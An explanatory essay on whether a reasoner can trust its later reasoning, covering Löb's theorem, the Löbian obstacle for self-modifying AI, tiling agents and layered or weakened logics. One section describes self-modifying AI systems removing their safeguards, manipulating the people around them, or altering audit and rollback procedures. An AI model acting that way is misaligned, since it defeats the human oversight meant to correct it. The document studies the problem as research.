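# Can a reasoner know in advance that its later reasoning will resemble its present reasoning?

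## What it means for a reasoner to trust its later reasoning

A reasoner is any system, human or artificial, that draws conclusions by rules and acts on them. People learn new methods and drop old ones, and a computer program can rewrite its own code or write a second program to take over its work. The problem of self-trust is whether a reasoner has good reason, before such a change, to rely on the conclusions it will reach afterwards. Logicians, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have worked on this problem, often with different aims.

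Suppose a program, A, controls the gates of a dam. A opens a gate only after deriving, from its stored facts and sensor readings, that the opening will not flood the town downstream. These derivations are slow, so A has written a faster program, B, and may hand the dam over to it. Handing over the dam is also an action subject to A's rule, so A must first derive that the town will be safe with B in control. B, like A, will open a gate only after deriving that the opening is safe. A therefore needs a general assurance that whenever B derives that an opening is safe, it is safe.

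B is A's successor, which can be either a new reasoner that takes over A's task or A itself a year later, after many small revisions. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see no deep difference between the two cases. To such an agent, its future self is one more part of its environment.

### Rules, proofs and probabilities

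An inference rule lets a reasoner draw a conclusion from statements or evidence. Modus ponens, for example, lets a reasoner conclude "the lake rises" from "if it rains, the lake rises" and "it is raining". Rules for predicting from past cases are also inference rules. With such a rule, a reasoner can conclude that the lake will probably rise after this storm because it has risen after every storm on record.

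A proof system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and inference rules for deriving further statements from them. Euclid's geometry is an early example. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose A's axioms include the claim that the river below the dam can carry 500 cubic metres of water a second, when the real figure is 400. A may never derive a contradiction from this, but it will still derive that a release of 450 is safe, and that release will flood the town.

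Much reasoning uses probabilities instead of proofs. A reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, and updating means revising them as evidence comes in. For instance, A's prior might give a 1 per cent chance that a gate has jammed shut. After an order to open, the lake keeps rising nine times in ten if the gate has jammed and one time in ten if it has not. If A sees the lake keep rising, the probability of a jam becomes (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8 per cent. A second, independent observation of the same kind would raise it to 45 per cent. But if A had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would stay at zero however high the water rose, so no amount of evidence would correct a mistake of that kind.

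### Three separate questions

A reasoner that asks whether it can trust its later reasoning may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether its later rules will be the same as its present ones, which is a question of prediction. The second is whether it would keep its rules if it could change them. Rules that it would keep are called reflectively stable. The third is whether the later rules lead to truth, which for a proof system is the question of soundness. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others, though people often conflate them under the heading of self-trust.

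If A's code sits in memory that nothing can overwrite, A can confidently predict that its rules will be the same next year, even if it has worked out that one of them is wasteful and would replace it at once if it could. Conversely, A might prefer its present rules to every alternative even though a technician will replace them the next day.

Stability does not guarantee truth either, as the wrong river figure shows. No release so far has exceeded 400 cubic metres a second, so nothing in A's records contradicts the axiom. If A has to choose between a successor that uses the figure of 500 and one that uses the correct figure of 400, A's axioms imply that the corrected successor would refuse safe openings and so do the job worse. A will therefore keep the error at this and every later review, until a flood exposes it. Conversely, a reasoner whose rules are all sound may have good reason to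 give them up. If B's rules are different, equally sound and much faster, A should hand over to B, and none of the old rules need remain afterwards.

Approving of one's own way of thinking is also weaker than being stable in it. The entry *reflective stability* on the forum LessWrong defines a stable agent as one that would build only successors that think as it does in the respect at issue. Its example of an agent that may approve of itself without being stable is a satisficer, which is content with any outcome above some threshold. A satisficer will approve a successor of its own kind, but it may equally approve one that seeks the best obtainable outcome, because it expects that outcome to clear the threshold too. An agent that values only paperclips meets the definition of stability, so being stable does not show that an agent's values are worth having.

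The word "trust" is ambiguous in the same way in the technical literature. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another when it does not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They add that this is always relative to a particular range of possible modifications. An agent with no better option therefore trusts by default. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a mathematical treatment of uncertainty about logical facts, self-trust instead means confidence that one's continuing reasoning will produce accurate outputs. A, which has the wrong river figure, trusts a like-minded successor in both senses, but its confidence in the successor's accuracy is misplaced.

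### Expecting success without predicting the steps

A could avoid the whole problem if it could foresee and check everything B will do, but chess shows why this is difficult. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, according to the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers had decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make. They could hardly have known, because anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains. As people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become more confident that it will win but less sure of its next move.

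A belief in someone's skill can predict results even if it predicts no moves. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a weak player who tries to guess the next move of Kasparov and then of a lesser grandmaster. In any given position he will make the same guess for both, because he can only pick the move that looks best to someone at his own level. His belief that Kasparov is stronger instead affects who he expects to win when the two play each other. *Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong entry, makes the general point that the consequences of Deep Blue's moves are easier to predict than the moves themselves.

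Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares applied this to self-improving programs in their work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. According to the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a self-improving agent can reason only abstractly about successors smarter than itself, because if it could foresee their every action, it would already be as intelligent as they are. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The point about intelligence needs some qualification in B's case, because given more time, A might be able to do everything B does. A could in principle trace B's every step, but this would take at least as long as doing the work, and A would lose the speed for which it wrote B.

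Under the Vingean principle, no account of self-trust may base trust in a successor on predicting exactly what it will conclude or do. In formal work, this becomes a rule about syntax. According to Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, a reasoner should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, expressions such as "every" and "some". A may derive that every opening B orders will be safe, but not by going through a list of the openings.

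People meet this requirement all the time. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a future self. Yudkowsky gives an example over a much shorter span, in which a chess player that can model its own thinking has to decide whether to spend another minute on a position. It cannot know what it will think in that minute, or it would not need to think it. But it would stop if it expected its further thinking to be aimed at losing.

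Standard decision theory offers little help here. Its Bayesian form assumes logical omniscience: the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, if such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it knows exactly which policy that self will follow. It therefore has nothing to take on trust, whereas a real reasoner does, because it needs time to calculate.

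### The circle

Deep Blue's programmers could judge the program using their own reasoning rather than the program's. By Yudkowsky's account, they had studied how it searched through possible continuations of the game and had come to a well-justified belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. A lacks this advantage because it has to judge B by A's own rules. If B is simply A at a later date, B's rules come from those same rules, so any doubt about B's reasoning also applies to the reasoning A would use to settle it.

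Self-trust is hard because any assurance a reasoner has about its later reasoning comes from its present reasoning. If the present reasoning has a fault, the assurance may have the same fault. A would compare B's figure of 500 with its own wrong river figure, find that they agree, and approve. Further checks do not remove this circularity, because A must use its present rules to choose the checks and interpret the results. An outside reviewer does not remove it either, at least from A's standpoint, since A would need grounds for believing the reviewer.

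Despite this circularity, a reasoner can find errors by examining its own reasoning. If A derives both that an opening is safe and that it is not, at least one of its axioms or rules must be faulty. A favourable result is much weaker evidence. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent proof system that can express statements about its own proofs will prove that all its theorems are true.

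Demski and Garrabrant see dangers in trusting one's future self, whether with or without a reason. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. If they instead trust their future selves without any reason, they tend to be consistent but unsound, and may put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

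A version of the circle appears in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's work on tiling, in which a set of properties persists because no version of an agent has a motive to change them. One of their theorems shows that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof assumes that the agent's decisions never fail to coordinate with each other. They write that the agent in effect trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not because of any feature of how it decides.

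### Safeguards that a system would remove

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* traces the wish for a logic that can establish its own reliability back at least to David Hilbert. The question of whether a reasoner can trust its successors arose much later, in work on AI systems that modify themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whose research MIRI supported through workshops in 2012 and 2013, modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced the word "tiling" for this pattern.

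A designer can give a system a safeguard, such as A's rule against flooding the town. If the system can rewrite itself and would do better by its own standards without the rule, the safeguard will last only until the system can remove it. Demski and colleagues therefore hold that a highly capable system must not only start with desirable properties but also have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing its own code or by manipulating the people around it.

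That point is about goals, but it extends easily to inference rules. Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property can usually persist on its own, because every other property that the argument for its persistence relies on must persist too. B might keep A's rule against flooding word for word but adopt a worse method of estimating the river's flow. It would then flood the town after deriving, by its own rules, that the town was safe.

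In 2015, Fallenstein and Soares still placed human-level machine intelligence in the domain of futurism. By October 2026, Pu, Gao and colleagues were surveying AI systems that revise the mechanisms governing their later updates (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). They warn that if those mechanisms can also alter the procedures for auditing or rolling back a change, later revisions may undermine human oversight.

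Researchers disagree about what could assure a reasoner that its later reasoning can be trusted. Some conclude that proof cannot, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the formal obstacles to repeated self-improvement. Others think that proof is enough if the logic is suitably restricted, and Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, would require a proof for every change to a self-modifying system. Others use probability, and study reasoners that expect their later beliefs to be no worse, on balance, than their present ones. Some philosophers hold that logic is necessary for any mind and so will survive any other change, while their opponents think that minds could reason by other rules. Engineers tend to rely on a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change before it takes effect, although Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The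 Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that in the fully general case no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else.

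## The case that a reasoner cannot prove its own later reasoning sound

The claim that proof cannot give a reasoner this assurance rests on a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI says its researchers often cite the theorem because it illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. The dam program A is in that position when it considers handing over to B. B will act on whatever A's rules can prove, so A has to reason about what its own rules can prove.

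### Statements about proofs

Suppose A's proof system, T, includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T can then express statements about its own proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and we can encode any such string as a number, as a computer does when it stores text. "This string is a correct proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which a mechanical calculation can check. For any statement φ, logicians write □φ to mean that φ has a proof in T.

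The statements φ and □φ are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky writes in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* that he first learned to separate a statement from its quotation and its proof while studying mathematical logic. If φ is "the lake will stay below the crest tonight", then □φ is the claim that φ follows from T's axioms. The lake may stay low even though T cannot prove that it will, and if one of the axioms is wrong, T may prove φ on a night when the lake overflows.

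Löb's proof uses three facts about □ that logicians call the derivability conditions. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves φ, and the arrow means "if … then".

- **If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.** When T proves something, it can also prove that it does, because checking a finished proof is a calculation and T can reproduce any calculation.
- **T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).** T can prove that a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ. This is modus ponens inside the □.
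- **T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.** T can prove that whenever it proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it.

None of these conditions allows the step from □φ to φ. Anyone who believes T is sound will accept □φ → φ for every φ, because that is what soundness means. Löb found out which of these statements T can prove.

### Löb's theorem

**If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.** That is, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. Norrish, in the university lecture slides *Gödel II*, calls this "by far the weirdest result of the course". For example, if T is consistent, it cannot prove the false statement 2 + 2 = 5. The statement "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" is therefore true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, but T cannot prove it.

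The idea behind the proof comes from Curry's paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, the dam will hold." Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, the dam will hold, and since we have supposed it is true, the dam will hold. This shows that if the sentence is true, the dam will hold. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the dam will hold. We have reached this conclusion without any evidence about the dam. The paradox does not arise in T because T cannot define truth for its own sentences. T can define provability, however, and Löb made a similar argument with "provable" in place of "true".

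He used a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". In symbols, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). A technique developed by Kurt Gödel allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way. It is similar to writing a program that prints its own code. L describes how to assemble a formula, and the resulting formula is L.

Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T can then prove each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
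2. □L → □(□L → φ). T can prove that it proves line 1, and then applies modus ponens inside the □.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). T applies modus ponens inside the □ again.
4. □L → □□L. This is one of the derivability conditions.
5. □L → □φ. This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ. This follows from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
7. L. Line 6 is equivalent to L, by the other half of the definition.
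8. □L. T has just proved L, so it can prove that it does.
9. φ. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

The derivation first uses the assumption at line 6. The first five lines work for any φ and show only that a proof of L would give a proof of φ. The assumption lets T infer φ from the claim that φ is provable, so T can prove L and therefore φ.

The theorem settled a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked about self-reference. Gödel had constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G". The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a section of a free textbook, explains that T cannot prove G without contradicting itself, since it would then prove both that G is provable and that it is not. Henkin asked whether T proves the opposite sentence, H, which is equivalent to "T proves H". Proving H would not lead to the same contradiction, but that alone does not show that T proves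 it. T proves □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

### Why a proof of one's own consistency is bad news

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, written ¬□⊥. In classical logic, denying a statement is the same as saying that it implies a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. This formula is □φ → φ with ⊥ in place of φ, so by Löb's theorem, if T proves it, T also proves ⊥. A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

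Gödel proved this, his second incompleteness theorem, in 1931, before Löb's result. LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) derives it from Löb's theorem in the way given here. One reader of those notes asked whether Löb's theorem is a formal way of showing that you cannot prove you are not insane. That is close, but the result is stronger, because if A proved within T that T is consistent, its engineers would know that T is inconsistent and should switch A off. The lack of such a proof is not evidence for or against T's consistency, since every consistent system of this kind lacks one.

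People can sometimes prove a system consistent by working outside it, as when they use set theory to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But they then have to trust set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

### Why A cannot approve B

Let x be a full description of an opening, including the gates, the level of the lake and the flow of the river. Let safe(x) mean that the opening will not flood the town. B uses the same system T as A and orders an opening only after proving it safe. By reading B's code, A can prove:

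*For every x, if B orders x, then □safe(x).*

Before it hands over the dam, A needs to prove something slightly different:

*For every x, if B orders x, then safe(x).*

The missing step is □safe(x) → safe(x), for every x. Suppose the engineers add this to T as a new axiom, with □ now referring to the enlarged system, since B will use that system too. Let x be opening every gate at the height of the spring flood. The axiom gives □safe(x) → safe(x), and by Löb's theorem the system then proves safe(x). It proves the same for every other opening, so A will open the gates during a flood because it has a proof that this is safe. If T also contains enough hydrology to prove that this would flood the town, it is now inconsistent. A system that accepts □φ → φ for every φ, not only for statements about safety, proves every statement.

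In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report that the most straightforward model of tiling agents runs into this form of the problem, which they named the Löbian obstacle. An earlier post, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, had already noted in a parenthesis that being unable to trust a proof system like one's own may be an issue for self-modifying AIs.

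A can still prove □safe(x) → safe(x) for any particular opening it has already proved safe. This does not help, because A would have to work through the openings one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out. If B shows A a finished proof, A can check it and accept the conclusion, but A cannot accept the conclusions of proofs it has not seen.

The obstacle does not affect A's daily work. A is programmed to open a gate once it has proved that doing so is safe, and it can do this without proving that its proofs are reliable. The problem arises only when A has to predict what will happen if someone, possibly A itself, acts on proofs in T. Another reader of LaVictoire's notes pointed out that even a program with no plans to change itself meets the problem if it tries to work out why it should not destroy itself. Suppose A could prove that the town is safe for a year with the gates locked.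 If A had to choose between locking the gates and staying in charge, it could prove the first option safe but not the second.

Proving a successor sound is no easier when the successor is cleverer. In LaVictoire's example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 considers building Deep Thought 2.0, which has the same goals and greater powers of deduction. In the straightforward model, version 1.0 can prove that version 2.0's deductions are reliable only if both versions are unreliable. A strong system can, however, often prove a weaker one sound. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a game in which an opponent keeps offering a program replacements for itself. The program AI(7) can recognise replacements with lower numbers as safe, but not another copy of AI(7). Even if the opponent offers only lower numbers, the sequence ends at AI(0), which cannot recognise any replacement as safe.

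The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's well-known Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. A MIRI paper quoted in the discussion of LaVictoire's notes considers whether such a machine could justify a very slight change to its own proof searcher. The natural argument for the change is that the new version will also make only rewrites it has proved useful. This argument works only if the machine can show that what the new version proves is true.

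One of LaVictoire's readers suggested that even if A cannot prove that B is reliable, it could prove that B is reliable *if A is*, and that this might be enough. The engineers could build this into A in two ways. They could give T an axiom stating that T, with this axiom included, is consistent. T would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Or they could leave T alone and let A act whenever T proves "if T is consistent, this action is safe". That rule leads to no contradiction, but following it amounts to acting on proofs in a stronger system, T plus the statement that T is consistent. If B follows the same rule, A has to trust that stronger system, which A itself is now using, so the original problem returns.

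### Continue, Quit or Explode

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* illustrates the difficulty with an endless line of agents, numbered from 0, each of which chooses one of three actions.

- **Quit** ends the game and pays 0.
- **Explode** ends the game and pays −10.
- **Continue** pays agent n the amount 2^(−n), plus whatever agent n + 1 goes on to obtain.

Agent 0 therefore earns 1 for continuing, agent 1 earns a half, agent 2 a quarter, and so on. If everyone continues forever, the payments from agent 0 onwards add up to 2, and those from agent n onwards add up to 2^(1−n). That is the best outcome for every agent. But if a later agent is going to explode, the agent just before it should quit.

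Each agent has a finite list of action-payoff pairs, sorted from highest payoff to lowest. It goes down the list until it finds a pair for which PA proves that the action yields at least that payoff, and then takes that action.

Suppose the first pair on agent 1's list is Explode with a payoff of 1. Exploding actually pays −10, so if PA is consistent, the check fails, and agent 1 moves down its list and does not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that exploding pays at least 1, and agent 1 would explode at its first check. To rule out an explosion, agent 0 would therefore have to prove in PA that PA is consistent, which it cannot do. The highest payoff it can prove for continuing is 1 − 10, or −9, while it can prove that quitting pays 0. If its list includes a payoff above −9 and no higher than 0, agent 0 quits and gives up a possible 2 because it cannot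 rule out an explosion that will never happen.

Now suppose the lists are changed so that every agent first checks whether continuing pays just below the full amount. Agent 0 checks for at least 1.9, agent 1 for at least 0.9, and agent 2 for at least 0.4. Let C be the statement that every agent continues, and suppose PA proves C. Then PA can prove that continuing brings each agent at least the payoff in its first check, so every first check succeeds and every agent continues. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and the agents continue forever.

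So the same theorem that blocks self-trust elsewhere produces it here, because if PA were inconsistent, a successor's first check would succeed whatever it was about. The successor would then do whatever it had asked about first, whether that was exploding or continuing. Agent 0 cannot rule out the inconsistency, but it can trust a successor that would be harmless even then. In this model, a successor can even ask about quitting first, for a suitable payoff above 0, because agent n would still keep its 2^(−n) if agent n + 1 quit. Agent 0 loses this trust if the successor checks on exploding before it makes the right check on continuing.

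*A simple model of the Löbstacle* concludes that such loops do not look like a robust foundation for trusting one's successors. That seems right, because the order of a list has nothing to do with how well an agent reasons. With suitable payoffs, listing the actions alphabetically would produce agents that trust each other, while listing Explode first would produce agents that quit, though no agent would explode in either case.

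### Does the obstacle matter to reasoners that do not rely on proof?

In forum debates in 2013 and 2014, critics of MIRI's work argued that the obstacle loses most of its interest because people act on much less than proof. A person may decide to start writing down odds before making decisions, and judge correctly that this will improve her thinking. People also predict their own behaviour reasonably well, and Löb's theorem has never stopped them. If evolution produced reasoners that this obstacle does not hinder, the critics said, engineers may well do the same in the ordinary course of building AI, and nobody needs to solve the problem in logic first.

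LaVictoire's readers had similar doubts. One saw nothing in the literature on AI or cognitive science to suggest that agents work deductively. Another asked why self-trust has to be possible in pure logic before a programmer can achieve it in code, since numerical methods often solve particular cases of problems that are intractable in pure mathematics. LaVictoire replied to the second that researchers study exact proof systems because theorems about them are easier to prove, and that they hope many of the findings will hold in messier conditions. Some findings do, such as Löb's theorem, which has a version for proof searches of limited length, so limited time and memory alone do not exempt A from it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a more basic objection, that a formal logic, which manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning, is on its own a poor model of how an agent in the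 world reasons, and that correcting the model removes the basis for the difficulties.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that rely on proof because independent risks accumulate over many self-modifications, though they did not claim that a realistic AI would work this way. If each self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, the chance of surviving a billion of them is only 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some risk of this kind. With proofs, the main risk is that an axiom is false, and all billion modifications share that single risk.

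One critic replied that the risks need not stay constant. If they run 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent however many modifications follow. A defender asked what would make them fall so fast. Another critic, a statistician, proposed using martingales, random processes in which steps towards failure are, on average, at least balanced by steps away from it. Suppose a measure of a system's soundness ranges from 0, meaning permanent failure, to 1, and never falls on average. If it starts at 0.95, the chance that the system never fails is at least 95 per cent, for any number of steps. Another participant, who worked through this bound, replied that it mostly restates the goal, since nobody had said what the measure would be or how to keep it from falling.

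Critics also pointed to program verification, in which engineers routinely prove that particular programs behave safely, although no general method can do this for all programs. Such proofs usually trace what a program will do. A could verify a modest change to its sorting routine this way without meeting the obstacle. It cannot trace a distant successor that nobody has designed yet, so it has to argue that each version will check the next one correctly, and that argument again requires the step from "proved safe" to "safe". The obstacle is that the program cannot take this step, which engineers themselves rely on when they let a program change itself only if it has a proof of safety.

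The critics are right that the theorem does not limit a reasoner that acts on a standard other than proof in a fixed system. Humans show that such reasoners can function, but not that their confidence in themselves is well founded, or how to build a machine whose confidence would be. One of LaVictoire's readers suggested that people avoid the obstacle because they do not run on formal systems and sometimes accept new axioms. The reply was that people predict one another by evolved rules of thumb that nobody yet understands formally, so "not running on formal systems" is no guide to making good decisions.

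A reasoner could use probabilities instead of proofs. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the proof that self-trust is impossible does not apply there. But Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues offered basic results of that kind in 2025, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

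Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left the probabilistic problem open, partly because later evidence can change a probability but cannot undo a proof. If A thinks an opening is 99 per cent likely to be safe, a single reading from a cracked sluice may lower B's estimate to 20 per cent. A therefore cannot assume that B will act on A's estimate.

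## The case that proof is enough if the logic is layered or weakened

Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can prove about itself. It does not stop a system from proving a weaker system sound, and it does not apply to a system that fails to meet one of the theorem's conditions. Either approach could let A rely on a proof when handing the dam to B, though always with some drawback.

### A chain of weaker systems

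Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. If A reasons in T₁₀₀ and B reasons in T₉₉, A can approve B, because A's axioms let it take the missing step from "T₉₉ proves this opening safe" to "this opening is safe".

B can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₈, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₇. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀, which has no axioms of this kind, so it cannot approve a successor even as strong as itself. If the program is replaced once a week, the chain ends in less than two years. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this kind of chain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) and do not find it a satisfactory solution.

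A could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead, but even a trivial change to the program would use up a level. Infinitely many levels do not help either. A system T_ω that contains the axioms of every finite level can prove any one of those levels sound, but the successor must then use a particular finite level, perhaps the billionth, and each later change uses up one of the levels that remain.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built one link of such a chain in working software. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), and a copy of HOL defined inside HOL itself. If a user shows that the inner copy proves a statement, the software lets them conclude that the statement is true. It does this by generating a proof that the statement means the same thing inside and outside the copy. It also needs an extra assumption, comparable to the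 existence of an infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. The inner copy cannot use this assumption itself, so for systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

### Chains that never end

A chain of systems in which each proves the next consistent cannot loop back on itself. If T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But such a chain can continue forever without looping, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling contains an example.

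In this chain the numbering runs upwards. Each system Tₙ consists of PA and the following axiom, in which ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory:

*Unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.*

PA can check by calculation whether a particular number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so every system in the chain proves the next one sound.

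The systems are also consistent, provided that ZFC is. Suppose some number n encoded a contradiction in ZFC. The axiom of Tₙ would then have no effect, so Tₙ would amount to PA, Tₙ₋₁ would amount to PA plus the soundness of PA, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove this finite chain consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by exhibiting the contradiction, and could then conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

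Unfortunately, Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are not sound, because every one of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose PA could prove that every system proves this. Then Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZFC inconsistent. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, Tₙ would itself prove ZFC inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that every system proves ZFC inconsistent. Each system therefore implies that the chain stops at some number, although it never does.

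Fallenstein's own chain, which he developed with Paul Christiano, replaces "whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true" with the weaker "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". These systems are sound if ZFC is consistent. They also let A approve B for one kind of goal. Suppose B's system proves that the town will never flood. If the world is computable and the town did flood on some day, a long enough calculation would show it. B's system could reproduce that calculation, so it would prove both that the town floods and that it never does. Since A knows that B's system is consistent, A can conclude that the town will never flood.

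This chain suits A's safety rule, but A cannot use the same argument for a goal such as refilling the lake eventually. If B's system wrongly proves that the lake will be full one day, there may be no finite calculation that contradicts it. Each successor is slightly weaker, because each system proves something that the next cannot. From some point on, however, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

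Other chains can do somewhat better. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reviews what is known about how much each system can prove about the next. A computer program can list an endless chain in which each system correctly proves that the next is reliable about claims such as "every alarm is eventually answered". No program can do this for claims such as "from some day on, the dam never leaks". Łełyk and Walsh show that chains of this stronger kind exist under some ways of describing them, but the chains' definitions are too complicated for a program to follow, so they are of little use to A, whose successors are programs written by programs.

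Even in the chains that work, PA cannot prove that every program in the line will be able to justify the next handover, although each one can.

### An unspecified number of levels

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a construction in which every successor uses the same system. They call it parametric polymorphism. The system has an extra symbol, κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Its axioms of trust amount to this:

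*If κ is greater than 0, then whatever this system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.*

Suppose A may act only after proving that the town will be safe for κ days, counting from today. A wants to hand over tomorrow to B, which uses the same system and the same rule. A knows that B will act only after proving that the town will be safe for κ days from tomorrow. If κ is greater than 0, A can conclude from the axiom that the town will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. A can check for itself that the town will be safe today, which brings the total to κ days. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A can therefore approve B, and B can use the same argument to approve its own successor.

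This system is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom of trust is trivially true, so everything the system proves is true of 0. If κ is 1, the axiom is equivalent to that fact, so everything the system proves is true of 1 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later whole number in turn. But the axioms must allow κ to be 0. If the engineers added the axiom that κ is greater than 0, the system would prove itself sound for every statement that does not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

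A reader of the post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* thought that a later agent in the line would eventually discover that κ was too small and fail to build an equal successor. The reply was that these agents never discover anything about κ and can always build one. This is right, because A has to think of B's κ as one less than its own, but B starts again with κ. A does give up the ability to prove that the town will be safe forever. It can prove only that the town will be safe for κ days, although the engineers, reasoning outside the system, can see that this holds for every value of κ.

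### "Assertible" instead of "true"

A reasoner might also call its theorems something weaker than true. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds the word "assertible" to arithmetic, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. If a statement holds, a reasoner may infer that it is assertible. But there is no general axiom that assertible statements are true, because such an axiom would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the axiom itself.

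Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle for claims about assertibility, so a reasoner may not assume that a statement either is assertible or is not. Both restrictions are necessary because the language can express "This sentence is not assertible", which would lead the reasoner to affirm a contradiction if either restriction were missing. With both in place, the reasoner can prove that sentence false without contradiction.

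In exchange, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Suppose B is only A's assistant, and reports whenever it has proved that an opening of the gate is safe. In an ordinary system, A would have to check the proof itself, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. In Weaver's system, A can infer from the report that "this opening is safe" is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if a statement would permit an action, the fact that the statement is assertible permits it too, which lets A open the gate.

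The rule also helps where checking proofs would not. Suppose A may lock the gates for good only if the town would then be safe on every future day. A might be able to prove that for each day there is a proof that the town is safe on that day, but be unable to prove that the town is safe on every day. Under Weaver's axioms, a general statement is assertible if each of its instances is, so A may act.

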